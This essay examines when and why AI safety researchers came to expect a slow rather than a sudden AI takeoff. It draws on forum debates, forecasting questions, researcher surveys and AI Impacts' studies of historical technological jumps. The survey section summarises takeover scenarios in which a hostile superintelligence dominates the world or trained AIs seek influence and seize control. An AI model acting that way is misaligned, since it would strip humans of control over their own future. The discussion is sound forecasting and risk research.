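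Hanson, who was outside the AI safety community, noticed a change in the same month. In *Expand vs Fight in Social Justice, Fertility, Bioconservatism, & AI Risk* (2019), he recalled that his debate with Yudkowsky had been about a small team whose software might become a superintelligence over a weekend and enslave or destroy the world. The people he now read and talked to mostly worried that individual owners would lose control of individual AIs, in a competitive world with many such systems. He thought the new worry was weaker, because whoever lost control of an AI would bear most of the harm and so had good reason to be careful. Many of these people would say that he had misunderstood them, but he had argued against the old scenario for more than ten years and would have recognised it if he had still been hearing it. His remark doesn't show when the change happened, or whether the people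 he now talked to had ever held the old view.

Sammy Martin replied to such accounts in early 2020 that the change was smaller than it looked. He was responding in particular to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who had said on a podcast that many of the most prominent people no longer made Bostrom's arguments, though he had no idea how common each argument was. Martin thought researchers had only become less confident in a sudden jump. The arguments of 2008 described what would happen if an AI better than humans at every relevant task began to improve itself, and most researchers still expected extremely fast progress from that point. Christiano had said much the same in an interview. The disagreement was about whether weaker AI would already have sped up research and changed the world before then.

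If Martin was right, researchers' views changed less than the evidence-driven account suggests. Few people had rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion, so the change required only some reason to think that AI would become very useful before the explosion began. Martin thought the loss of confidence in a jump was justified, but his three main reasons were already in the essays of 2018.

### The exchange of July 2020

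The longest discussion of when and why views had changed took place on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI risk a priority. In July 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, answered questions on the forum about a newly released interview in which he explained why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. He had recorded the interview about a year earlier, around the middle of 2019, so his doubts predated both the scaling-law paper and GPT-3, which OpenAI published in spring 2020.

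In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier, people around him had felt that the risk from AI was very high and that AGI would probably arrive soon and suddenly. They had even debated whether to encourage students to start a doctorate in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they finished. He warned that he might be exaggerating and that his experience might not be typical. But he was "pretty confident" that average views had shifted over the previous three years, and that people now gave less probability to a sudden jump and to a very early AGI.

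Garfinkel did not think new evidence could fully explain why people had changed their minds. Many of the influential arguments for continuous progress could have been made more than ten years earlier, and some had been. He believed Christiano's essay had been quite influential, and saw no clear reason why someone could not have written it in the mid-2000s. Some people had also become more optimistic because modern AI learns from data instead of following hand-written rules, but learning systems had largely overtaken rule-based ones by the time Bostrom's book came out. He also knew of little new evidence that AGI was far away, apart from the fact that nobody had built it yet.

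The dates Garfinkel gave support his argument. The three years he described ran from July 2017 to July 2020, and thirty of those thirty-six months had passed when the scaling-law paper appeared. But he showed only that the arguments did not require new evidence. New evidence may still have helped them persuade people, since an essay that someone could have written in 2005 might not have persuaded anyone then, before the success of deep learning.

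Garfinkel suggested several other causes, though he said he was still confused about what had happened. In his account, researchers had put too little effort into criticising the older arguments in the years just after *Superintelligence*. Members of the community had also deferred too much to one another, and had often underestimated how uncertain and how optimistic its prominent figures were. He added that people with less gloomy views had joined and gained influence. He concluded that if the evidence had changed little and average views had changed a lot, the community must have made a mistake at some point, and might have done so recently by giving up correct views.

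Max Daniel, who moved in the same research circles, wrote the main reply, and he remembered things differently. When he began to follow the subject closely in mid-2016, he could already make out the main positions of 2020, including Christiano's and that of Yudkowsky's organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the summer of 2017 he often heard, sometimes from staff at key organisations, that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model" of AI risk. Rapid takeoff did not seem to him a particularly common view at a meeting on AI strategy around the end of that year.

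If Daniel's dates are right, even Christiano's essay came too late to have started the change. But the old model of AI risk may have lost favour for reasons unrelated to takeoff speed. Daniel's main written evidence from 2017 was a post by Daniel Dewey about his reservations regarding some of MIRI's research, and someone could share Dewey's reservations while still expecting a sudden jump. Daniel's memory of the strategy meeting is more relevant, but it concerns one event. Christiano and Grace, writing within months of that meeting, both thought that many people in the field still took fast takeoff seriously.

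Daniel also doubted that many individuals had changed their minds. Most people he could think of with a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same one, and so did he. He had shared an office for months with people whose views he thought were badly wrong, but had never discussed the subject with them. He attributed the shift to the arrival of a younger generation, mostly trained in machine learning and closer to Christiano than to MIRI. He named Shah, Adam Gleave and Garfinkel himself as members who had become prominent.

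Shah answered that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's, and that Daniel was wrong about the researchers' backgrounds. Shah had been a doctoral student in programming languages, and Gleave, as far as he remembered, had worked on distributed systems. Garfinkel was in international relations, and Christiano had a doctorate in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected they had all turned to machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought machine learning work would achieve more. Daniel agreed about these researchers but still thought more people were entering the field from machine learning than before.

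The correction means that the opinions these people held about AI safety led them to machine learning, rather than the reverse. Newcomers may still have changed the average opinion. Shah was a newcomer, and he said he had no view on takeoff until he read the posts by Christiano and Grace.

The three also disagreed about whether people had seriously suggested that there might not be time to finish a doctorate before AGI. Daniel had never heard anyone suggest it seriously. He remembered only a joke by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had avoided a question about dates by saying that there would be time. Shah had heard the suggestion, and wondered whether people talked differently in the San Francisco Bay Area and in Europe. The field was so small that the city someone worked in could determine which views seemed normal to them.

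The answer depends just as much on who is counted. Elsewhere in the thread, Garfinkel wrote that the classic view of AI risk was by then more common outside the core of AI safety research than inside it. When he raised problems with the classic arguments, the safety researchers he spoke to mostly agreed, although he noted that they were not a random sample. Daniel may therefore have been describing core researchers, who had changed their minds early or had never held the classic view, while Garfinkel was describing a wider community that changed later.

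### Who moved, and from where

The table lists the people who described their own views. The third column gives each person's initial view, as far as they stated it.

| Who | When they wrote or spoke | Earlier position | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader of Christiano's post | 2018 | Thought that slow takeoff underrated AI | Towards continuity | The reply to the chimp argument |
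| Another reader of the post | 2018 | Already knew Christiano's view | Away from continuity | The post was less convincing than expected |
| Yudkowsky | 2018 | Fast takeoff | None | Missing steps in the argument |
| The reader who asked for rebuttals | April 2019 | Partly deferred to supporters of fast takeoff | Towards slow takeoff | No convincing rebuttal |
| Garfinkel | Mid-2019 and July 2020 | Probably close to the older view | Away from the older view | New criticisms and better versions of old ones |
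| Shah | December 2019 | No view | Strongly towards continuity | The posts by Christiano and Grace |
| Daniel | July 2020 | Not stated | No significant change | None needed |

Nobody in the table mentions a measurement of how AI systems improve with size. Garfinkel and Daniel both wrote after GPT-3 was public, but neither gave it as a reason to expect continuity. Daniel mentioned it only to say that other people took it as a sign that transformative AI would come soon.

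Seven people are a very small sample, and they chose to speak. In November 2019 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the claim that most researchers were moving away from fast takeoff. The commenter suspected that researchers who expected a sudden jump soon were less likely to say so publicly. They might not want to frighten people, make the field look eccentric, appear to be raising money through fear, or draw attention to the methods they thought most dangerous. The commenter admitted this was speculation. Another participant was sceptical because the community tended to admire people for holding unpopular or alarming opinions. If the suspicion was correct, public statements made the field's shift look larger than it was.

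Private discussion makes the dates uncertain as well. Grace wrote in 2018 that much of the evidence seemed to exist only in personal conversations. When Adamczewski's document appeared, one reader guessed that people had already discussed it at length in private, and felt discouraged from commenting. Daniel thought Christiano might have held his concerns all along and only explained them more publicly later. In each case the true date would be earlier than the published one, and so even longer before the 2020 scaling laws.

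Memory is a problem mainly for the July 2020 exchange, in which people were describing the mood of three years earlier. Garfinkel could not clearly remember his own views from that time. The 2018 comments depend less on memory, because the commenters wrote down the essay's effect on them soon after reading it.

The starting positions in the table help to reconcile the two accounts from 2020. None of the people who moved towards slow takeoff described having been firmly committed to a fast one, and Yudkowsky, the most committed, did not move. One would expect this even if everyone gave the arguments the same weight. Suppose the arguments had a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of slow takeoff. A newcomer with no view, starting at 50%, would then give slow takeoff an 80% chance, while a veteran starting at 10% would rise to only 31% and still expect a fast takeoff.

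Now suppose the field consists of ten such veterans and thirty such newcomers join it. The average belief in slow takeoff rises from 10% to about 68%. Garfinkel would see a large shift, Daniel would know hardly anyone who had changed sides, and both would be right. Even if no arguments had persuaded anyone, the newcomers' arrival would have raised the average to 40%. So in this example, about half of the shift comes from people joining with an open mind, and the other half from arguments that were public by February 2018.

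## Surveys and forecasting questions on takeoff speed

The recollections of seven people can't show how a whole field's views changed, and nobody appears to have surveyed AI safety researchers with the same question about takeoff both before 2018 and after 2020. The closest substitutes are a public forecasting question that opened in 2018, a poll and a survey from the second half of 2020, and three surveys of machine learning researchers.

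Small differences in wording can greatly change the answers to such questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked some machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. These events are nearly the same, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Comparing takeoff figures from differently worded surveys therefore gives very little evidence about whether views changed.

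### The Metaculus question

Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast future events. Its question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* uses Christiano's definition, so a "yes" means a slow takeoff. It opened on 29 March 2018, about five weeks after Christiano's essay and almost 22 months before OpenAI's scaling-law paper. It seems to be the only numerical measure of belief in slow takeoff that was running both before and after the 2020 results.

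*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gave the earliest dated value found, 69%, in April 2022. There is no published value for January 2020, when the scaling-law paper appeared, or for May 2020, when GPT-3 did. Metaculus has a timeline of each question's full history, so someone with access could probably fill this gap.

The Metaculus forecast was 57% by the winter of 2024–25 and again in April 2025, when 221 people had answered and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 40% to 65%. The latest value found, from October 2025, is also 57%, with 222 forecasters. Only one person had joined in those six months, so the steady figure may partly reflect old forecasts that nobody had updated.

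The fall from 69% to 57% is a move towards fast takeoff, equivalent to a Bayes factor of about 1.7. It happened over a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This is the only recorded change, and it counts against the idea that watching language models improve makes people expect a slow takeoff. But the people answering may also have changed, and they are not a sample of safety researchers.

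It is also unclear how the forecasters interpreted the question. On another Metaculus question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020), 92 forecasters gave a 43% chance of this happening before 2050. Either kind of takeoff would normally produce such an interval, because output that doubles in one year has usually also doubled over the four years ending then. The chance of a slow takeoff before 2050 should therefore be no higher than 43%. The 57% forecast for a slow takeoff only makes sense if the forecasters who gave it assumed that some kind of takeoff would happen, or were looking beyond 2050, or if the two groups disagreed. If they assumed a takeoff and the two groups agreed, the chances before 2050 would be about 25% for a slow takeoff and 18% for a fast one.

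Two related Metaculus questions do not show whether researchers came to expect slow takeoff before or after the scaling-law evidence. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) applies the same pattern to slower growth and stood at 61%, but it had only 45 forecasters and opened too late. *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) opened nine days before the scaling-law paper. Its 174 forecasters gave a 58% chance that output would grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI, but this could happen in either kind of takeoff.

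### The LessWrong poll of November 2020

In a LessWrong post of 20 November 2020, readers could enter probabilities for questions about AGI by clicking on a scale. The author thought people used "slow" and "continuous" in too many ways, so one question was meant to use Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. But the question as worded was whether the growth of world GDP, rather than GDP itself, would double over four years before it first doubled within one year.

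The mistake changes the meaning of the question, because growth doubles when it rises from 1.5% to 3% a year, which can happen in an ordinary recovery from a recession. After a reader pointed this out, the author added a corrected question but kept the original because people had already answered it. The post therefore contains answers to two different questions.

The corrected wording also had a problem. One commenter thought it quite likely that AI would kill everyone before output grew that fast. Someone with this view expects neither doubling, so they could give a low answer because they expect a catastrophe first, not because they expect one kind of growth over the other.

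Several people estimated the risk of catastrophe in the comments, but no one gave an estimate for the growth question. The poll came ten months after the scaling-law paper and about six months after GPT-3, so even a perfectly worded version would have shown only what readers thought by then.

### The safety researchers' survey of August 2020

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) has the best sample of AI safety researchers. The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, at organisations including MIRI, FHI, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy. Of these, 75 (56%) replied, a much higher response rate than in the surveys of machine learning researchers.

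The survey asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. It did not ask directly about takeoff, but the scenario closest to fast takeoff was "Superintelligence", in which a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two more scenarios came from Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like". In one, AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. In the other, developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and the AIs eventually take control. The last two were war and deliberate misuse.

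The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other scenarios". For the "Superintelligence" scenario, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. By August 2020, these researchers saw a sudden takeover by one AI as one danger among several. They had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

In the same survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the shift. However, Clarke and colleagues warned that respondents may have found fast takeoff as plausible as before but come to think that other scenarios would happen first.

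Adding new scenarios can lower an old scenario's share of the risk even if nobody changes their mind about takeoff. Suppose a researcher thinks in 2015 that there is a 4% chance of catastrophe from a sudden takeover and a 2% chance from all other AI scenarios. The takeover then accounts for two thirds of the risk. After reading about other dangers, the researcher raises the second figure to 8% and leaves the first at 4%. The takeover now accounts for one third. Something like this probably happened to some respondents, since almost all the alternative scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

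In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one of its authors acknowledged that the scenarios were not properly mutually exclusive and advised readers to treat the results only as signposts.

Respondents compared their current view with the one they held in their first year, which might have been 2010 or 2019, and they could have changed their minds at any point up to August 2020. The 69% figure therefore supports the claim that many researchers moved away from the older picture of AI risk, but it does not show whether they did so before or after January 2020.

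### Machine learning researchers, 2016 to 2023

Only the AI Impacts surveys asked takeoff questions both before and after 2020 and published the answers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences and received 352 replies in May and June 2016. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and again in autumn 2023, when 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals took part.

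The three takeoff questions start from "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first is how likely global technological progress is to accelerate dramatically after that point. The second is how likely AI is to become vastly better than humans. For the third, respondents read an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and estimated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The table gives the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets.

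| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive progress within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

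The answers for the first two years did not change, although the scaling laws and GPT-3 both appeared between the first survey and the second. Machine learning researchers do sometimes revise their forecasts. In 2022 they gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, and in 2023 they moved that date to 2047.

These researchers were well placed to know about the scaling results, so one might expect their answers to have shifted if those results were strong evidence about takeoff. The lack of a shift counts weakly against the evidence-driven account, because the questions, like Bostrom's test, cover only what happens after machines reach human level.

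Medians can also hide small changes when people answer in round numbers. If many people answer exactly 10%, the median stays at 10% until a fairly large group moves across it. In 2016, the middle half of the answers about AI becoming vastly better within two years ranged from 1% to 25%.

Another limitation is that many of these researchers may never have come across Christiano's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. The surveys therefore can't show how people who knew both the arguments and the scaling results would have weighed them.

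The 2016 survey gives some support to the explanation that newcomers changed the field, because it partly supplied the poll that Yudkowsky had asked Hanson for in 2011. At least half of respondents gave no more than a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans within two years of surpassing them. Newcomers with typical machine learning views would have lowered the safety field's average belief in a very fast takeoff. But the median respondent thought the argument for much faster progress within five years had about an even chance of being right. The survey therefore fits Hanson's claim that most senior researchers thought a sudden jump very unlikely only for the more extreme versions of takeoff.

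People who choose to work on AI safety may also differ from their former colleagues, and poll results can vary greatly with the group asked. In an older poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked several kinds of AI expert about machine intelligence, its risks and how fast it would develop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, respondents from the philosophy of AI and similar fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while those in technical research put it at around 7%.

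### Interviews and impressions since 2023

*Big Picture AI Safety*, a study on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four thought a "hard takeoff" was likely, in which AI that can do AI research leads to superintelligence within months, days or even hours. One thought it was unlikely. One interviewee found it highly plausible that the main transition would take less than a month, while another expected it to take between several months and a couple of years.

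Not every interview covered every topic, so the other twelve people may have held any view. The interviewer chose people partly to get a range of opinions, and nobody from MIRI was available. Even so, finding four supporters of hard takeoff without MIRI suggests that the idea had not disappeared from the field.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger describe interviews with 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Those at the companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements towards automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automating research, although 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive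 growth. So a researcher can expect gradual progress up to automated research and an explosion afterwards.

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guessed that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance thought of language models as being on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. Byrnes disagreed, expecting a different kind of AI to go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. He said that most safety researchers regarded this scenario as extremely unlikely or already refuted.

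His figure is an impression rather than a count, and it fits poorly with *Big Picture AI Safety*, in which seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model with some changes, but four expected something quite different. If 95% of the field had agreed with the seven, a random sample of 17 would have a less than 1% chance of including four or more people who disagreed. However, the sample was not random, and views may have changed by 2025.

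Byrnes's category is also hard to check with a survey. He wrote that many people in it would readily agree that AI methods might change in important ways, but would answer every other question as if they expected no such change. Such a person might tell an interviewer that human-level AI will look quite different from a language model, and Byrnes would still count them among the 95%.

Expecting a smooth path from language models to AGI is also different from expecting slow takeoff. One reader replied to Byrnes that his own expectation of a fairly slow takeoff did not depend much on language models reaching AGI. He based it partly on what he had seen of current AI and partly on the tendency of technologies to appear first in a bad version, an argument close to the one Christiano made in 2018.

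Insiders' impressions of their own field are generally unreliable. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that the people its organisers talked to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood on disputed questions. Garfinkel and Daniel had encountered the same problem in 2020.

### What size of shift the samples could detect

If half of a field holds some view, two random samples of n members, taken a few years apart, will give somewhat different results by chance. By the usual 95% standard, a difference suggests a real change only if it is larger than about 1.96 × √(0.5/n). The table applies this formula to the sample sizes described above. The formula assumes random sampling, which none of the studies achieved, so the true margins are wider.

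| Sample | People | Smallest clear change in the share holding a view |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, the 2023 question on the argument for faster progress | 299 | 8 percentage points |
| WilliamKiely's question on Metaculus | 92 | 14 points |
| Clarke and colleagues | 75 | 16 points |
| Field and colleagues | 25 | 28 points |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | 17 | 34 points |

Two random samples of 17 safety researchers would probably have been enough to detect a large shift, such as a fall from 80% to 35% in the share who expected a fast takeoff. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) collected answers from about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, so finding enough people was not the obstacle.

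A survey of 75 people before the scaling-law paper and a different 75 afterwards could easily miss a shift as small as nine percentage points, the change produced by one smooth curve in the earlier Bayes factor example. Asking the same people both times would work better, because differences between individuals would no longer add noise to the comparison.

The main thing missing is a baseline, since we found no pre-2018 survey of safety researchers about takeoff. The full history of the Metaculus question might show whether forecasters changed their predictions in early 2020, but it would begin five weeks after Christiano's essay, so it could not show how many people the essay had already persuaded.

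## Historical studies of sudden technological progress

In February 2018, AI Impacts and Christiano both appealed to the history of technology, in which sudden jumps seemed rare. AI Impacts was still checking whether they were. It published its first cases in the winter of 2014–15 and its full results in April 2020, less than three months after OpenAI's scaling-law paper. Researchers who came to expect slow takeoff in 2018 or 2019 could therefore have used only the early part of the study, and the finished study contained more jumps than the early part had suggested.

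### How AI Impacts measured a jump

According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts gathered about ninety possible cases of sudden technological progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering money for good examples, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. It never finished investigating around fifty of them, often for lack of data.

The researchers also had to choose what to measure. A new cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, might change how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, what clean cotton costs, or how many workers get hurt. They preferred measures that people naturally care about and that had usable historical records. They avoided measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as how much seltzer one shop delivers to one street each week.

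Next they drew the past trend, nearly always as a straight line or an exponential curve. If progress had clearly sped up at some point, they measured the trend from there. They then converted the new gain into years of progress at the old rate and subtracted the years that had actually passed.

In an invented example from the methodology, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new device takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the jump is 95 years. The jump would be smaller if the trend were exponential. With growth of a third of a percent a year, getting from 600 to 800 would take about 86 years, making the jump about 81 years.

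*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives figures for a real case of sudden progress, the George Washington Bridge in New York. The record span for a suspension bridge rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. That increase would have taken about 133 years at the old rate, so the bridge was at least 130 years ahead of the trend. Measured against an exponential trend through the same two points, it was only about 54 years ahead.

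AI Impacts called a jump "large" if it exceeded 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend. The second label matters because a new data point can easily fall far from a trend line fitted to sparse or erratic data.

### The results of April 2020

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported on 38 trends. Ten events caused robust jumps of more than 100 years, and five more caused robust ones of between 10 and 100 years. Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trend was too unclear for this to be remarkable. The table lists the ten largest clear cases. Their sizes, where available, come from the project's main page, which AI Impacts (2015) updated until 2021.

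| Event | Year | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 100 |
| The ship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
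| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
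| A new class of superconductors | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of these advances had little practical benefit at first. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after a month.

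Sixteen of the 38 trends concerned features of products, such as the size of ships, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, including the less clear ones. The other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends measured something close to a product's main purpose, and none of them had a large jump. A random six of the 38 trends would have about a 4% chance of including no large jump. These results give some support to AI Impacts' 2018 argument that progress is smoother in the things people pay for, though Grace's categories were loose and six trends are not many.

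Other findings are less favourable to a gradual takeoff. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The much faster growth after a jump may therefore matter more than the jump.

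Transatlantic flight shows how gradual improvement can produce a jump. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft needed a range of about 1,600 miles to make the crossing, and by 1919, when they had it, they were about four times as fast as the liners. An AI that is already quick and knowledgeable, but makes too many mistakes to finish a long job, could improve in the same way. Grace thought someone who followed the separate trends could have predicted such a jump in missiles, so it need not be surprising.

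Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years' progress. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was a few years ahead of a very short trend.

### Nuclear weapons

People on both sides of the takeoff debate cite nuclear weapons as an example of sudden progress, and the measurements support this. According to Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, the energy in a given weight of explosive doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then more than eleven times in one step. At 550 years or more per doubling, that step equals at least 6,000 years of progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* later put the jump at about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions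 about the trend.

The cost of explosive energy did not improve in the same way. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. Each additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed the bombs, raises the figure to $111,000 when spread over the nine built by the end of Operation Crossroads in 1946. These numbers are rough, and the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, not the rest of the bomb, but they show no sign of a sudden drop in cost in 1945.

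The cost comparison between nuclear and ordinary bombs depends on whether it includes delivery. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, pointed out that one plane could deliver a nuclear bomb, while delivering the same energy in ordinary bombs took many planes, which cost far more than the bombs they carried. If a bomber carries ten tons, a 20-kiloton bomb replaces 2,000 bomber loads. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have fallen suddenly even though the cost of explosive energy did not.

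In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace gave two reasons for the jump. The first is that nuclear reactions release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of weight as chemical ones, with a wide gap between the two. The second is that a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so Grace thought that nobody could have built a weak nuclear bomb first and improved it later. This matters because a technology with great potential can start out only slightly better than its rivals, as the first turbojet cars to beat the land speed record did.

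A commenter disagreed, because the United States later built a nuclear weapon with the force of only 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from low-grade plutonium would mostly fizzle. Someone else replied that even the small weapon was extremely powerful for its weight. Neither of them knew the answer to the important question, which was whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build than a strong one in 1945. A participant in the discussion of *observed patterns around major technological advancements* thought people gave too much credit to the physics of the chain reaction. Much of the work was producing enough uranium and plutonium, an industrial problem on which progress can be gradual.

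Nuclear weapons also test two arguments for continuity. If Christiano's argument about investors is right, nothing should suddenly become a great bargain. Nuclear weapons seem to fit, because they were powerful but very expensive. Grace considered a similar explanation in 2015 and rejected it for this case. Nobody had looked at a slightly worse nuclear weapon a few years earlier and decided against it. Physicists mostly did not consider such weapons plausible until around 1939, and the American government was soon spending a noticeable share of national income on them.

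AI Impacts' own 2018 argument is better. It holds that the extra effort put into crossing a valuable threshold uses up the gain from crossing it. Grace suggested that the United States paid for speed, for instance by enriching uranium in several ways at once, until the bombs cost about as much for their power as ordinary explosives. This would explain why explosive power did not suddenly become cheaper. But the power of a single bomb still jumped, and a government that could afford one had a weapon nobody else could match. An AI that cost as much as it was worth could give its owner the same kind of advantage, so continuity in value for money would not rule out a fast takeoff.

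### Two broader searches

AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it could not say how common jumps are in general. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had contributed cases to the project, tried to find out in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. Relying mostly on the Wikipedia article for each, he judged that 19 had seen a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list.

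Sempere guessed that a third of the 12 would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter method, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8%. A member of the AI Impacts team offered a partial check, replying that the group had examined eight of the technologies on his list and found large, robust jumps in three. Sempere admitted that his method relied heavily on his own judgment, and that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them.

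These percentages cover a technology's whole history, whereas the takeoff debate is about one stretch of it. Sempere found that among technologies with a big jump, the first came after 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. From this he estimated a chance of about 1% a year. If 8% of technologies have a large, robust jump at some point, then at that rate the chance of one in any particular decade is below 1%.

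For AI, Sempere raised the figures to 30% and 2% a year, which gives between 5% and 6% for a decade. He said he had not done this in a principled way. One reason he mentioned was that GPT-3 might itself have been a jump for language models, so for him the new evidence counted against continuity. His database dates from October 2020, after GPT-3 appeared.

The other search tested Christiano's definition of slow takeoff against economic history. AI Impacts published it on 14 April 2020, a day after Grace's results. It found two exceptions, in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The clearer one was between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years but had never before doubled within 4,000. The other was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when output doubled in 6,000 years. There is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years,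 and at the growth rate just before this period, doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

The second exception coincides with the beginning of farming. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list, because growth had already sped up enough beforehand. A takeoff that is fast by Christiano's test would therefore be more abrupt than the Industrial Revolution, but the beginning of farming may be a precedent. Christiano had meant his threshold to be faster than any historical precedent. When he learned of the exceptions in 2021, he accepted that he had been wrong, though he suspected that better data would weaken them. He may be right, because estimates of output in 4000 BC are mostly guesses about population.

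### How far the history applies to AI

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends it examined. The group described its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it had gone looking for jumps. People who expect continuity can argue that ordinary trends should contain even fewer jumps, since researchers spent years looking for sudden progress, with cash on offer, and found no clear large jump in two thirds of the trends they examined.

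That reply depends on how well the searchers could guess where the jumps were. Penicillin, for instance, caused no jump that AI Impacts could find in syphilis cases or deaths. Grace thought that how important an invention sounded was only loosely related to how abrupt it was. The team also found many jumps where it had not particularly expected them. If the suggestions were little better than random, selection did not inflate the count much, and the true rate for ordinary trends could be close to a third.

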